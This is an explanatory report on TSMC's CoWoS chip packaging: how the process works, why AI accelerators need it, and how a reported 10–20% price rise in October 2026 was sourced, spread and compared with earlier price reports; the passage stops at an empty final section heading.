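# TSMC's reported 10–20% price rise for CoWoS chip packaging (October 2026)

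## What is CoWoS, and why do AI chips need it?

CoWoS, short for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, is a manufacturing process that joins several pieces of silicon into one large component. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) developed it and has used it in volume production since 2012. Today it mainly connects AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, to their memory. In late October 2026, Taiwanese newspapers citing unnamed supply-chain sources reported that TSMC was preparing to charge 10–20% more for CoWoS. TSMC had not confirmed this when the report spread.

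The process is much older than the AI boom. TSMC's *CoWoS* product page lists a programmable chip from Xilinx as a customer product in 2012 and Nvidia's Tesla GP100 in 2016. By August 2019, TSMC counted more than 60 product designs in production or development, and demand has grown further since generative AI arrived in late 2022.

### Where packaging comes in

TSMC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design and sell. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, according to its annual report. Each product starts as a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across, on which TSMC's machines build transistors and wiring layer by layer. The finished wafer carries a grid of circuits, each of which becomes a die when a saw cuts the wafer apart.

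A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are far too small and close together for a circuit board. To protect the die and connect it to the board, the packager mounts it on a substrate, a small multilayer board with fine contacts on top for the die and larger solder balls underneath for the circuit board. AMD (2025) says the foundry usually sends its finished wafers to an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT), which mounts the processors on substrates, connects them to other processors and checks them for errors. The largest OSAT is ASE, of Taiwan.

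Packaging one die on one substrate is routine. AI accelerators need several dies in one package, with much denser connections between them than a substrate can carry. The industry calls this advanced packaging, and CoWoS is TSMC's main version of it for AI chips.

### Why the memory has to sit beside the processor

An AI accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* explains that for each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. AMD estimates that a model with trillions of weights needs trillions of computations and hundreds of billions of memory requests to produce one token.

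AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked vertically and placed right next to the processor. AMD's current accelerator, the MI455X, has 12 stacks with a total of 432 gigabytes, which it can read at 23.3 terabytes a second. The previous model, the MI355X, had eight stacks with a total of 288 gigabytes and could read them at 8 terabytes a second. Nvidia's Rubin also has 288 gigabytes, which it can read at up to 22 terabytes a second.

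A rough calculation shows why memory speed matters as much as capacity. At 23.3 terabytes a second, the MI455X can read its entire memory about 54 times a second. A model that filled the memory and used every weight for every token could therefore give a single user at most about 54 tokens a second, however fast the processor. On the MI355X, the limit would be about 28. Real systems do better because one read of the weights can serve many users at once and many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but the limit still rises with memory bandwidth.

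Bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each, and HBM gets its bandwidth mostly from having many wires. Each stack of HBM4, the current generation, has a connection 2,048 bits wide, twice the width of the previous generation. ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, puts the total width for the MI455X at 24,576 bits. Dividing the chip's bandwidth by that width gives about 7.6 gigabits a second per wire, which is slow compared with the memory on a gaming graphics card.

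The hard part is finding room for 24,576 data wires. In a test package that TSMC engineers presented in 2023, the solder balls facing the circuit board were 1 mm apart. The "microbumps" that join dies inside a CoWoS package are 30 to 60 micrometres apart, so between 280 and 1,100 of them fit in the area that one ball takes up. Microbumps need equally fine connections beneath them. The interposer, a thin layer between the dies and the substrate, provides these and carries the wiring from die to die. The paper on the test package, *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* (Hou, Lee and colleagues), says that adding an interposer increases bandwidth between processor and memory and reduces the energy used per bit transferred.

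### How TSMC builds a CoWoS package

*CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a second TSMC paper from 2023 by an overlapping team (Hu, Liang and colleagues), describes the sequence in detail. In the original version of the process, the interposer is made of silicon and is built first. TSMC takes a wafer and builds several layers of copper wiring on it, along with vertical connections called through-silicon vias that will carry signals and power down to the substrate. The interposer has no working circuits of its own, but it does have capacitors etched into deep trenches, which hold charge close to the processor and steady its power supply. Hu and colleagues cite earlier TSMC work in which these capacitors cut the first dip in voltage by 72%.

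In the next step, called "chip on wafer", machines place the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on the uncut interposer wafer and bond them to it through the microbumps. Each die and stack is "known-good", meaning it has already passed its own test.

A liquid called underfill then flows into the gaps between the bumps and hardens, and a moulding compound encloses the dies. Amkor, an American OSAT, describes a similar process in which it moulds over the whole wafer and then grinds the moulding back (Amkor, 2018). The interposer also has to be thinned. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, TSMC does this after attaching the dies, grinding the interposer from below to expose the ends of the vias, and adds larger solder bumps to the exposed side.

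The packager then saws the wafer into modules, each an interposer with its full set of dies. It solders each module to its substrate and adds either a lid or a stiffening ring. Finally, it tests the finished package to check that the dies and all their connections still work.

How much a fault costs depends on the order of assembly. In TSMC's (2021) terms, CoWoS is a "chip last" process, meaning that TSMC builds the interposer, the wiring layer the dies sit on, before attaching any dies. If it finds a flaw in the interposer at that stage, it loses only the interposer. After bonding, a bad microbump joint, a crack from grinding or a flaw in the solder bumps can mean losing everything on the module, because a die can't be removed in usable form once the underfill has set. A failure during soldering to the substrate wastes the most, because all the earlier work is already in the part.

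This step is also difficult because silicon and the organic substrate expand by different amounts as they heat up, which bends the parts. Hou and colleagues found that a finished test package 91 mm square bowed by about 150 micrometres at 240 °C, a result they called excellent.

AMD's MI455X shows how reliable each placement must be. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* describes eight compute dies bonded on top of two larger base dies. CoWoS then joins those two assemblies to two input-output dies and the 12 HBM stacks, which makes 16 pieces to place. If each placement worked 99% of the time and nothing else went wrong, about 15% of packages would still fail, and nearly every failure would waste good parts. For 98% of packages to survive, each placement would have to work about 99.9% of the time.

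TSMC apparently reaches that level. Jun He, its vice president for advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that yields were above 98% for several customers' AI products, according to an English-language report by TrendForce, *ASE's SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu* (2026). The figure is TSMC's own and came without a definition of which steps it covers. AMD is relying on yields of this kind. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* points out that small dies have fewer manufacturing failures than big ones, so a design made of many small dies reduces the risk of defective silicon but adds the risk of defective joints.

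### Reticle size, and the three versions of CoWoS

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting a pattern from a mask, or reticle, onto a small patch of the wafer, then moving to the next patch and repeating. The largest patch it can expose at once is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. This area, called the reticle size, is the upper limit for any ordinary die. Hu and colleagues allow for a margin and count one reticle as about 830 square millimetres. This 3% difference explains why published areas for the same package do not always agree.

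Package sizes are given in multiples of the reticle size because the biggest processor dies already fill one reticle. TechInsights took apart Nvidia's B200 and found two dies of nearly full reticle size and eight HBM stacks (*NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, 2025). An interposer for such a chip has to cover the area of several reticles, and if it is made of silicon, it also has to be patterned by a lithography machine.

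TSMC gets around this in CoWoS-S, the version with a solid silicon interposer, by stitching. The machine exposes neighbouring patches with different masks so that the wires meet at the seams. TSMC reached about three reticles with four masks, and it now gives the limit as 3.3, or roughly 2,700 square millimetres. Hu and colleagues explain that going further is hard because more masks slow the machine down, the seams become difficult to align, a larger interposer is more likely to contain a defect, and fewer interposers fit on each wafer.

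CoWoS-R replaces the silicon slab with a redistribution layer, which is copper wiring in a polymer. This type of interposer has been in volume production since 2023. The polymer flexes, which absorbs some of the strain between the dies and the substrate, but the wiring is coarser, with lines no narrower than 2 micrometres.

CoWoS-L combines the two materials. Most of the interposer is moulding compound with copper-and-polymer wiring, and small silicon bridges are embedded in it where dies have to exchange a lot of data. The bridges have lines as fine as 0.8 micrometres and can hold vias and trench capacitors, as a silicon interposer can. Because each bridge is small, a defect wastes little silicon and TSMC doesn't have to stitch masks. TSMC can also reject bad bridges before embedding them. Hu and colleagues built a test package with three processor dies and eight HBM stacks on a 43 by 58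 mm interposer containing more than ten bridges. Their process adds the wiring layer on the underside of the interposer after the dies are attached, so a mistake in that layer could ruin good dies.

Makers of large accelerators have moved to CoWoS-L. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in January 2025 that the Blackwell generation would use "largely CoWoS-L" while the older Hopper chips stayed on CoWoS-S (Taipei Times, 2025). Blackwell's successor, Rubin, will probably use CoWoS-L too, since Huang also spoke of converting Nvidia's CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L. AMD kept CoWoS-S through its MI350 series, which includes the MI355X, and switched to CoWoS-L for the MI455X. Hopper, Blackwell, the MI350 series and the MI455X are confirmed cases, and none of them uses CoWoS-R.

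Without the silicon slab, packages have grown quickly. TSMC's first CoWoS-L package, at 3.5 reticles, entered volume production in 2024. In their 2023 paper, Hou and colleagues expected soldering to the substrate to become a bottleneck at five to six reticles. Jun He said a 5.5-reticle version was in high-volume production by August 2026. According to 张's Chinese transcript in *台积电法说会*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke of five reticles on the 15 October earnings call, though he was probably rounding. Wei also said that nine- and 14-reticle versions were in development, and Jun He expects the 14-reticle version by 2029. A square interposer of 5.5 reticles would be nearly 7 cm on a side, and one of 14 reticles nearly 11 cm, so each takes up far more of a wafer than the packages of a few years ago.

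### Who does which step

TSMC shares this work with outside packaging companies, known as OSATs. The industry divides the process into chip-on-wafer, which attaches the dies to the interposer, and wafer-on-substrate, which attaches the interposer to the substrate. TSMC has kept nearly all of the first step. OSATs have long done some of the second under licence from TSMC, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026), which names ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. A fault in the second step destroys the most finished work, because the dies are already attached to the interposer.

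The "price of CoWoS" also depends on how much of the work TSMC does. One customer might pay TSMC for the whole job, while another might pay TSMC for the interposer and the chip-on-wafer step and an OSAT for the rest. The same percentage rise would add different amounts to their bills.

Outsourcing the second half did not end the shortages. AnandTech's *TSMC* reported that TSMC had certified two OSATs for final assembly by 2023, but TSMC's own capacity was still the bottleneck. In August 2026 the Korean newspaper ETNews reported, from unnamed sources, that TSMC had decided to give much more chip-on-wafer work to ASE and other OSATs. Two months earlier, TSMC had signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor to expand their advanced packaging work together in Arizona, according to *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026).

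The OSATs' own CoWoS business is still small. TrendForce reported that ASE was aiming for about $300 million of CoWoS revenue in 2026. ASE raised its capital budget to $8.5 billion that year, with the latest increase focused on wafer testing, which sorts good dies from bad before assembly. SPIL broke ground in August on a plant that will do CoWoS packaging, but its first phase will not open until 2028.

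Some of TSMC's customers apparently want to go further. The Taiwanese news outlet Mirror Daily reported in June 2026, again from unnamed sources, that ASE and SPIL were building their own chip-on-wafer lines with backing from chip designers such as AMD. TSMC would make the processor wafers and ship them to the OSAT, which would do all the packaging.

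## What did the October 2026 report say, and how well is it sourced?

On 27 October 2026, the *Commercial Times* (工商時報), a Taiwanese business daily, reported that TSMC was preparing to charge 10–20% more for CoWoS because AI orders had outgrown capacity. It cited unnamed people in the supply chain. Chinese, Thai and American outlets published their own versions the same day. They agree on the rough size of the rise, but not on who would impose it or who has stopped bargaining over prices.

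### The claims

Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news service, wrote one of the fullest versions of the report, which 东方财富网 published as *需求旺盛、产能吃紧！台积电据传拟上调先进封装价格 涨幅最高20%* (2026). It gives two reasons for the rise. Demand for CoWoS used to come mainly from GPUs, the graphics processors that became the standard AI accelerators. It now also comes from server CPUs and custom AI chips. AI chips also take longer to test, which puts more strain on the plants that package and test them.

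The Chinese hardware site Expreview reported in its item on TSMC that final testing of Nvidia's Blackwell products takes about four times as long as it did for Hopper, and that Rubin may take seven times as long. If nothing else changed, a plant would need about four times as many testing machines to produce Blackwell chips at the same rate as Hopper chips. Expreview doesn't name anyone who measured the testing times.

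Cailian also reports that delivery times for packaging equipment have risen from 3–6 months to 6–8 months, because chipmakers are competing for delivery slots and suppliers can't expand quickly. Expreview, summarising an item by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, gives the increase as three months to six. Expreview probably garbled the range, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also drew on TrendForce and has eight months in its headline.

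Cailian cites analysts who expect TSMC's CoWoS capacity to pass 130,000 wafers a month in 2026 and reach 200,000 in 2027. Expreview gives an estimate of 260,000 by the end of 2028, double the 2026 level. These estimates are for different years and don't conflict.

The last claim is that customers no longer haggle and will place an order as soon as someone commits to a delivery date. The outlets differ on which customers these are.

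Neither the Cailian nor the Expreview version of the report gives a current price, states whether the percentage applies per wafer or per package, or distinguishes between CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L. Without these details, and because some customers pay TSMC for only part of the packaging work, readers can't convert the 10–20% rise into dollars from the report alone.

### How the report spread

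Three outlets name the *Commercial Times* as the source. The Thai news agency InfoQuest does so in a story carried by the news site RYT9 (2026), and the Chinese technology site ITHome does so in 凤凰网's *曝台积电先进封装拟涨价最高20%，因AI需求急剧攀升、产能持续吃紧* (2026). On the financial site Wallstreetcn, 许's *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压* names it too and mentions the newspaper's supply-chain sources. Some accounts mistakenly credit the *China Times*, probably because the two papers belong to the same media group.

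Tom's Hardware credits TrendForce, which cited supply-chain sources and local media. The "local media" were most likely the *Commercial Times* again, so TrendForce's story is probably not independent confirmation. TrendForce is a research firm, but its news desk works separately from its researchers and describes its job as curating industry news. The desk often draws on the *Commercial Times*. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) cites the newspaper, and so does its *TSMC’s CoWoS Prices May Rise 20%* (2024), about a 10–20% CoWoS rise that the newspaper had taken from Morgan Stanley.

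The other versions don't look independent either. Expreview's summary was online by 12:05 Taipei time, and InfoQuest, Cailian, Wallstreetcn and ITHome followed within two and a half hours. Some of their wording is close enough to suggest a common text. InfoQuest and Cailian both say that the AI building boom is raising costs across the chip industry while manufacturers rush to keep up, and ITHome explains the equipment delays in nearly the same terms as InfoQuest. Only Cailian's account of how TSMC buys equipment might be separate reporting.

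The claim also became firmer as outlets rewrote it. ITHome wrote that TSMC was "considering" a rise, then in the next sentence that it was "preparing" one. In a short item, *涨价来了！台积电CoWoS拟提价10%~20% AI 封测产能紧缺 客户优先保交期* (2026), 中财网, another Chinese financial site, stated as fact that TSMC plans to raise prices, without citing a source. Four days later, 24/7 Wall St. used the headline *TSMC Plans Up to 20% CoWoS Price Hike, Squeezing AI Chip Makers* (2026) but kept the word "reportedly" in the text. Neither outlet offered new evidence for the stronger wording.

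| Version | Source it credits | Who would charge more | Size of rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoQuest, on RYT9 | *Commercial Times* | Chipmakers, including TSMC, and OSATs | 10–20% |
| ITHome, on 凤凰网 | *Commercial Times* | TSMC | 10–20% |
| Wallstreetcn, by 许 | *Commercial Times* | TSMC | 10–20% |
| Cailian, on 东方财富网 | Taiwanese media | Foundries, including TSMC, and OSATs | 10–20% |
| 中财网 | None | TSMC | 10–20% |
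| Expreview on TSMC | TrendForce | TSMC | Up to 20% |
| Tom's Hardware | TrendForce | TSMC | Up to 20% |
| 24/7 Wall St. | Beth Kindig, an analyst, on X | TSMC | Up to 20% |

Both outlets that relied on TrendForce report only the top of the range, as does 24/7 Wall St. Someone who read only those reports could think 20% was the expected increase.

### TSMC alone, or the OSATs too?

Cailian and InfoQuest both report that outside packaging companies (OSATs) are preparing the same increase. The other versions mention only TSMC. The *Commercial Times* story probably included the OSATs, since a journalist shortening a story about TSMC is more likely to drop the smaller companies than to invent a role for them. But if Cailian and InfoQuest worked from the same summary, their agreement is little stronger evidence than one account.

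The difference matters to buyers because OSATs already do some of the final assembly. If only TSMC charged more, a customer could offset a little of the increase by sending OSATs as much of that work as possible. A general increase would remove that saving. It would also mean that the report describes a trend among several companies, which is harder to confirm or deny than a single decision by TSMC.

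### Who has stopped haggling?

Cailian reports that TSMC's packaging customers no longer have time to bargain. Expreview instead describes equipment buyers, reporting that the delays have forced TSMC to change how it purchases and that buyers who used to ask for discounts now care more about getting the machines.

Expreview is probably right, even though it seems to have got the delivery times wrong. Cailian's remark about customers comes directly after its passage on equipment delays and uses the same Chinese word for delivery time (交期). Further down, Cailian cites TSMC's equipment suppliers, who say that TSMC used to ask for a lower price, or for extra functions at the same price, when it placed its annual orders, but this year ordered the same machines at the existing price without renegotiating. This matches the behaviour in the disputed remark, with TSMC as the customer. Somebody condensing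 the original could easily have turned the equipment makers' customers into TSMC's customers. 中财网, for example, puts the equipment delays and the "downstream customers" in a single sentence.

TSMC's equipment buyers not haggling is evidence only that the company is in a hurry to expand. It doesn't show that equipment is getting more expensive, because suppliers say TSMC gave up its usual discount but did not pay more than before. If AI chip companies had stopped questioning the price of packaging, that would be direct evidence that TSMC could get them to accept the rise.

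Packaging customers may be just as eager. Expreview and the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (三立新聞網, *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成*, 2026) both report that delivery times for some packaging are also lengthening, but this doesn't mean customers will accept any price.

### When would the rise take effect?

InfoQuest, ITHome, Wallstreetcn, Cailian, 中财网 and Expreview give no start date for the price rise. The phrase "next year" comes from a post on X by Beth Kindig, the analyst 24/7 Wall St. quoted on 31 October. She may have had a source, or she may have assumed that packaging prices would change at the same time as TSMC's wafer prices, which other reports had already suggested would change in 2027.

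In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip design firms were receiving notices of higher foundry costs from the first quarter of 2027. This doesn't confirm her date, because the notices concern wafers and TSMC could change its packaging prices at a different time. A start in early 2027 is a reasonable guess, but it wasn't in the 27 October report as these outlets relayed it.

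### What TSMC has said

TSMC had not confirmed the report when Tom's Hardware published its story on 27 October. This is weak evidence either way, because TSMC negotiates prices privately with its customers and has little reason to discuss them publicly before the talks are over.

Cailian's story quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that CoWoS remains customers' first choice and that only TSMC makes five-reticle packages in volume. Wei said this on the 15 October earnings call, 12 days before the report, so he wasn't responding to it. His remarks help explain why TSMC might be able to charge more, but they aren't an announcement of a price rise.

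The other statement, from July, was about the price of making chips, including those on older production lines. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) reported that a TSMC spokesperson had described a price decision as "not opportunistic". The remark shows how TSMC defends its pricing in general, but it can't count as a comment on CoWoS.

### Evidence and commentary

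Wei is the only person Cailian names as a source, and he doesn't mention prices. The claims about the price rise, longer testing and equipment delays all come from people no outlet identifies, and the capacity figures are analysts' estimates.

How much the "supply-chain sources" know depends on which part of the chain they work in. A chip designer would know what TSMC had quoted it, but perhaps not what TSMC had quoted anyone else. An OSAT hoping to raise its own prices might welcome a story that everyone's prices are going up. Cailian identifies only the equipment makers by trade, and it cites them on TSMC's purchasing. They would know whether TSMC had asked for a discount on a machine, but would have much less reason to know what it was about to charge Nvidia.

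Other outlets added predictions about the effects of the rise. 许 wrote that it would increase costs for Nvidia and AMD and might push up the prices of iPhones and MacBooks. Cailian, InfoQuest and ITHome don't mention Apple, so the claim about Apple's prices looks like commentary rather than something the *Commercial Times* learned from its sources. 24/7 Wall St. inferred from the reported rise that either cloud companies would pay more or chipmakers' margins would shrink, but this inference is not further evidence that the rise is coming.

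三立新聞網 was more cautious, putting a question mark in its headline and calling the rise a rumour. It also reported that two smaller Taiwanese packaging firms, 華泰 and 超豐, were gaining orders because the largest companies were fully booked. Such orders would be a sign of tight capacity whether or not TSMC raises its price.

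## How does the report compare with earlier and later TSMC price rises?

The October 2026 report closely resembles one from June 2024, when the *Commercial Times* said TSMC would charge 10–20% more for advanced packaging from 2025. It isn't publicly known whether customers paid that increase. Reports of higher wafer prices have been more accurate, at least on the direction of the change, and several point to a large rise in 2027.

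### CoWoS price reports from 2023 to 2025

CoWoS was already scarce in 2023, when Nvidia's orders surged, but TSMC doesn't seem to have raised its price then. TrendForce's *Rumored AI Chip Demand Spurs Price Hikes at TSMC, UMC, ASE* (2023) describes increases elsewhere in the supply chain. United Microelectronics (UMC), a smaller Taiwanese foundry that supplied interposers for CoWoS, had reportedly started charging more for rush orders. Analysts thought TSMC would not raise its own prices arbitrarily, because that would disrupt production already scheduled for other customers. Their reasoning holds only if TSMC would have sold places in the queue to the highest bidder, because a general increase would not have disturbed anyone's schedule.

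By mid-2024 expectations had changed. TrendForce's *CoWoS Booming, TSMC Price Hikes Reportedly Imminent* (2024) summarises the *Commercial Times* report, which also described a rise of over 5% in the price of TSMC's 3nm wafers. (TSMC names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer, more expensive processes.) Nvidia, which then kept almost 80% of its revenue after direct production costs, had reportedly agreed to pay more for packaging to get capacity ahead of its competitors. TSMC was about to nearly double its CoWoS capacity, from 17,000 wafers a month to 33,000, so the newspaper's sources evidently didn't expect the extra supply to hold prices down.

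In August, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Raise 3nm & 5nm Prices Soon* (2024) reported a rumour of a CoWoS price rise but gave no figure. In November, TrendForce's *These Types of Chips Are Reportedly Facing Price Increases* (2024) again gave 10–20%, alongside a Morgan Stanley report that TSMC was considering a rise. TweakTown's *TSMC has price increases of 5-10% for 3nm, 5nm processes* cites the highest range, a rise of 15–20% from January 2025 reported by the Taiwanese news site LTN. These accounts may all come from the same few people, since bank analysts and newspaper reporters often talk to the same suppliers.

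Goldman Sachs's 2025 estimate was much lower, at 5% for CoWoS and 3% for processes below 5nm, according to Zuhair's *TSMC’s Chip Prices Expected to Climb Beyond Initial Estimates Amid Massive Demand*. Goldman expected larger rises if TSMC also tried to recover what it was losing from a stronger Taiwan dollar. The article doesn't specify which year's prices Goldman meant. If it meant 2025, the bank expected a quarter to a half of the rise newspapers reported. If it meant 2026, the estimate is for a further increase and can't be used to check the earlier reports.

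### Did the earlier increases happen?

There is no good public evidence either way for CoWoS. None of these accounts gives prices before and after a rise, or names a customer that was charged more. The closest to a customer's statement is from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who by June 2024 had agreed that TSMC's prices were too low and, according to TrendForce, would support an increase. That is evidence that Nvidia would tolerate a rise, but not that it paid one.

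TSMC's packaging revenue wouldn't settle the question either, because it would grow with the number and size of the packages even if TSMC charged the same for the same work.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC's pricing power stays intact as AI demand keeps fabs full*, mentions market reports in June that TSMC's advanced process and packaging prices would rise "again" in late 2026 and 2027. The word "again" hints that packaging prices had gone up before 2026, but one word in a summary of market talk is weak evidence. The passage is more useful for showing that rumours of a 2027 packaging rise were circulating more than four months before the *Commercial Times* story. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, had recently told reporters that the company did not rule out moderate price adjustments, though he wasn't speaking specifically about CoWoS.

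The evidence for wafer price rises is stronger than for CoWoS. TechSpot reported that TSMC had told its major customers in September 2025 to expect higher prices from January 2026 on processes below 5nm, with an average increase of 3–4% and up to 10% on the most advanced processes. In March 2026, SMM's *TSMC and Samsung Have Raised Prices for Wafer Toll Processing* (2026) cited TrendForce as stating that TSMC had raised prices across its 5/4nm, 3nm and 2nm processes. TrendForce was also the source of the September story, so it was following up its own report, and SMM's summary gives no percentage. Still, TrendForce was describing increases TSMC had already made, and no one has published an equivalent report about CoWoS.

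The size of an increase also seems to vary a lot between customers. In late 2024, TechPowerUp reported that the price of a 4nm-class wafer would rise 11%, from $18,000 to about $20,000, bringing the total increase since early 2021 to 25% for some customers. Talks with large smartphone makers such as Apple had been difficult. A range like 10–20% may therefore reflect differences between customers rather than uncertainty about a single list price.

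### Wafer prices for 2027

TSMC had apparently finished negotiating most of its 2027 wafer prices before the October report. Nikkei Asia reported on 21 July 2026 that the talks had begun in June and ended in July. Kalia and Shah's Reuters summary of the story gives a basic increase of 5–10% from the start of 2027, depending on the customer and product. TSMC would neither confirm nor deny the increase, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes*.

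Other evidence was consistent with this. Wccftech's *TSMC Follows Samsung and SK Hynix Into Price Surge* (2026) relayed a June report by the publication Culpium that TSMC was raising prices on most processes back to 7nm. J.P. Morgan expected increases of 8–10% on advanced processes, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026).

The same month, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) gave a much larger figure, based on the same Nikkei report. Nikkei's sources had described a 10–15% surcharge on orders for high-performance computing chips, the category that includes AI accelerators, when a customer wanted more than it had originally committed to buy. Tom's Hardware got 25% by adding the largest surcharge to the largest basic increase.

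Few customers would pay 25% more on their whole bill. Suppose a company commits to 100 wafers and later orders another 20. At the top rates, it pays 10% more for the first 100 and 25% more for the other 20, so its total bill is 12.5% higher than at the old prices. A company that stays within its commitment pays at most 10% more. Nikkei described the surcharge as covering chipmaking, and the summaries don't mention packaging.

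A Korean report in early October went further. According to IT之家's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026), it described a 6–8% rise on the most advanced wafers in the first quarter of 2027, on top of 10–20% already decided. Compounded, the two rises would total 17–30%. This is hard to reconcile with Nikkei's figures, unless the 10–20% already includes the surcharge.

On 17 November the *Commercial Times*, citing people at chip design firms, reported that foundries were telling them to expect wafer prices to rise by 10% to more than 20% in 2027. 科创板日报's *涨幅最高超20% 芯片代工环节或现调价 ASIC厂商毛利率承压* (2026) credits the newspaper, so this story and the CoWoS one both come from the same source. The designers estimated that their gross margins would fall by 4 to 5 percentage points if they couldn't raise their own prices. For a firm facing a 15% increase, this implies that it spends between a quarter and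 a third of its revenue on wafers.

黃 (2026), in *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成*, points out that the price-rise range in the November notices is clearly higher than the one in July. TSMC may be seeking larger increases, but Nikkei described TSMC alone, while the notices came from several foundries, including TSMC. TechSpot cites a TrendForce forecast that foundry prices will rise 5–20% in 2027, with the sharpest increases for 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size than the 300 mm wafers used for AI accelerators. The largest increases in the notices may therefore have little to do with AI chips.

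In July, 赵 reported in *台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价、预计涨幅为个位数百分比* that TSMC would set its 2027 prices for older processes in the fourth quarter. At the time, chip designers expected a single-digit percentage increase.

| Reported | Account | Packaging | Wafers | For | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | TrendForce | UMC's rush orders for interposers, no figure | None given | 2023 | No sign of a CoWoS rise at TSMC |
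| June 2024 | *Commercial Times*, in TrendForce | 10–20% | 3nm: over 5% | 2025 | CoWoS: unknown |
| Aug 2024 | Wccftech, in TrendForce | Rumoured, no figure | 3nm and 5nm: 8% | "Soon" | CoWoS: unknown |
| Nov 2024 | TrendForce, citing Morgan Stanley | 10–20% | 3nm: up to 5% | 2025 | CoWoS: unknown |
| Late 2024 | LTN, in TweakTown | 15–20% | 3nm and 5nm: 5–10% | Jan 2025 | CoWoS: unknown |
| 2025 | Goldman Sachs, in Zuhair | 5% | Below 5nm: 3% | Unclear | CoWoS: unknown |
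| Late 2025 | TechSpot | None given | Below 5nm: 3–4% on average, up to 10% | Jan 2026 | TrendForce: TSMC raised prices, size not given |
| July 2026 | Nikkei Asia, in Kalia and Shah | None given | 5–10%, plus surcharges | Start of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Oct 2026 | *Commercial Times*, in 许 | 10–20% | None given | No date | Not confirmed |
| Nov 2026 | *Commercial Times*, in 科创板日报 | No further rise yet | Several foundries: 10% to over 20% | 2027 | Not yet due |

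In every account that gives figures for both, packaging prices rise by more than wafer prices. The October report fits this pattern if its figure is compared with Nikkei's basic increase of 5–10%. So 10–20% is believable for CoWoS, but the same newspaper had already printed that figure two years earlier. If TSMC did raise its price by 10–20% in 2025 and does so again, CoWoS will cost 21–44% more than in 2024, before any other changes.

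### Packaging prices in November

Three weeks after the CoWoS report, sources in the same newspaper's November story said that packaging and testing prices had not risen again, although they might. "Again" refers to an earlier round of increases in 2026. DIGITIMES's *成熟製程、後段產能皆吃緊 IC設計業恐「有單沒貨、加價無解」* (2026) reports that UMC and other foundries began raising prices in the second quarter and that packaging and testing companies followed.

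In the version of the October report on RYT9, OSATs were preparing the same 10–20% increase as TSMC. Taiwanese chip designers are regular customers of OSATs and should be among the first to hear about an increase. By mid-November they had notices from their foundries but still described a packaging increase as only a possibility, which counts slightly against the RYT9 version.

It is much weaker evidence about CoWoS. The Chinese-language accounts use the word 封測, the usual name for the packaging and testing trade, which mostly means OSATs and ordinary packages. Many Taiwanese designers make power-management chips and other parts that need no interposer, so TSMC would have no reason to quote them a price for CoWoS. Alchip is one exception, and TechSpot expects it to ship more of its 3nm AI accelerator in 2027. But the designers in the story are anonymous, so it is unclear whether any of them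 buys CoWoS.

The timing doesn't rule out a rise either. The October report described preparations and gave no starting date, so if the increase begins in January, one would expect the price to be unchanged in November. If companies that do buy CoWoS reached the new year without notice of an increase, that would be stronger evidence against one. There seems to have been no further news in the first days of December.

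### Credit limits and cash terms

TSMC may also be changing how its customers pay. On 16 November the *Commercial Times* reported that the company was setting a credit limit for each customer. According to 东方财富网's *AI循环融资疑虑升温 台积电拟根据各公司信用额度供应产能* (2026), TSMC estimates how much it might lose if a customer failed to pay, looking first at the customer's balance sheet and then at past losses, competitiveness and business prospects. Customers must pay cash for any part of an order above the limit, and some must pay in advance to reserve capacity. TSMC also looks at the progress of the data centres the chips are meant for.

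*TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) credits the story to the Chinese site Kuai Keji and dates the first reports to 18 November. The *Commercial Times* reported it two days earlier, so Kuai Keji was probably repeating that report. TSMC had not confirmed the policy, but Cliff Hou, a senior vice president, said on 23 November that customers had not adjusted their orders for AI chips.

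Paying early costs money even if the price stays the same. A customer that borrows at 8% a year and pays six months sooner spends about 4% of the bill on extra interest. This could matter almost as much as the basic wafer increase to a young AI chip company with a low credit limit, though it would matter little to Nvidia. It is unclear from the reports whether the payment terms cover packaging as well as wafers.

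## Why does demand for CoWoS exceed supply?

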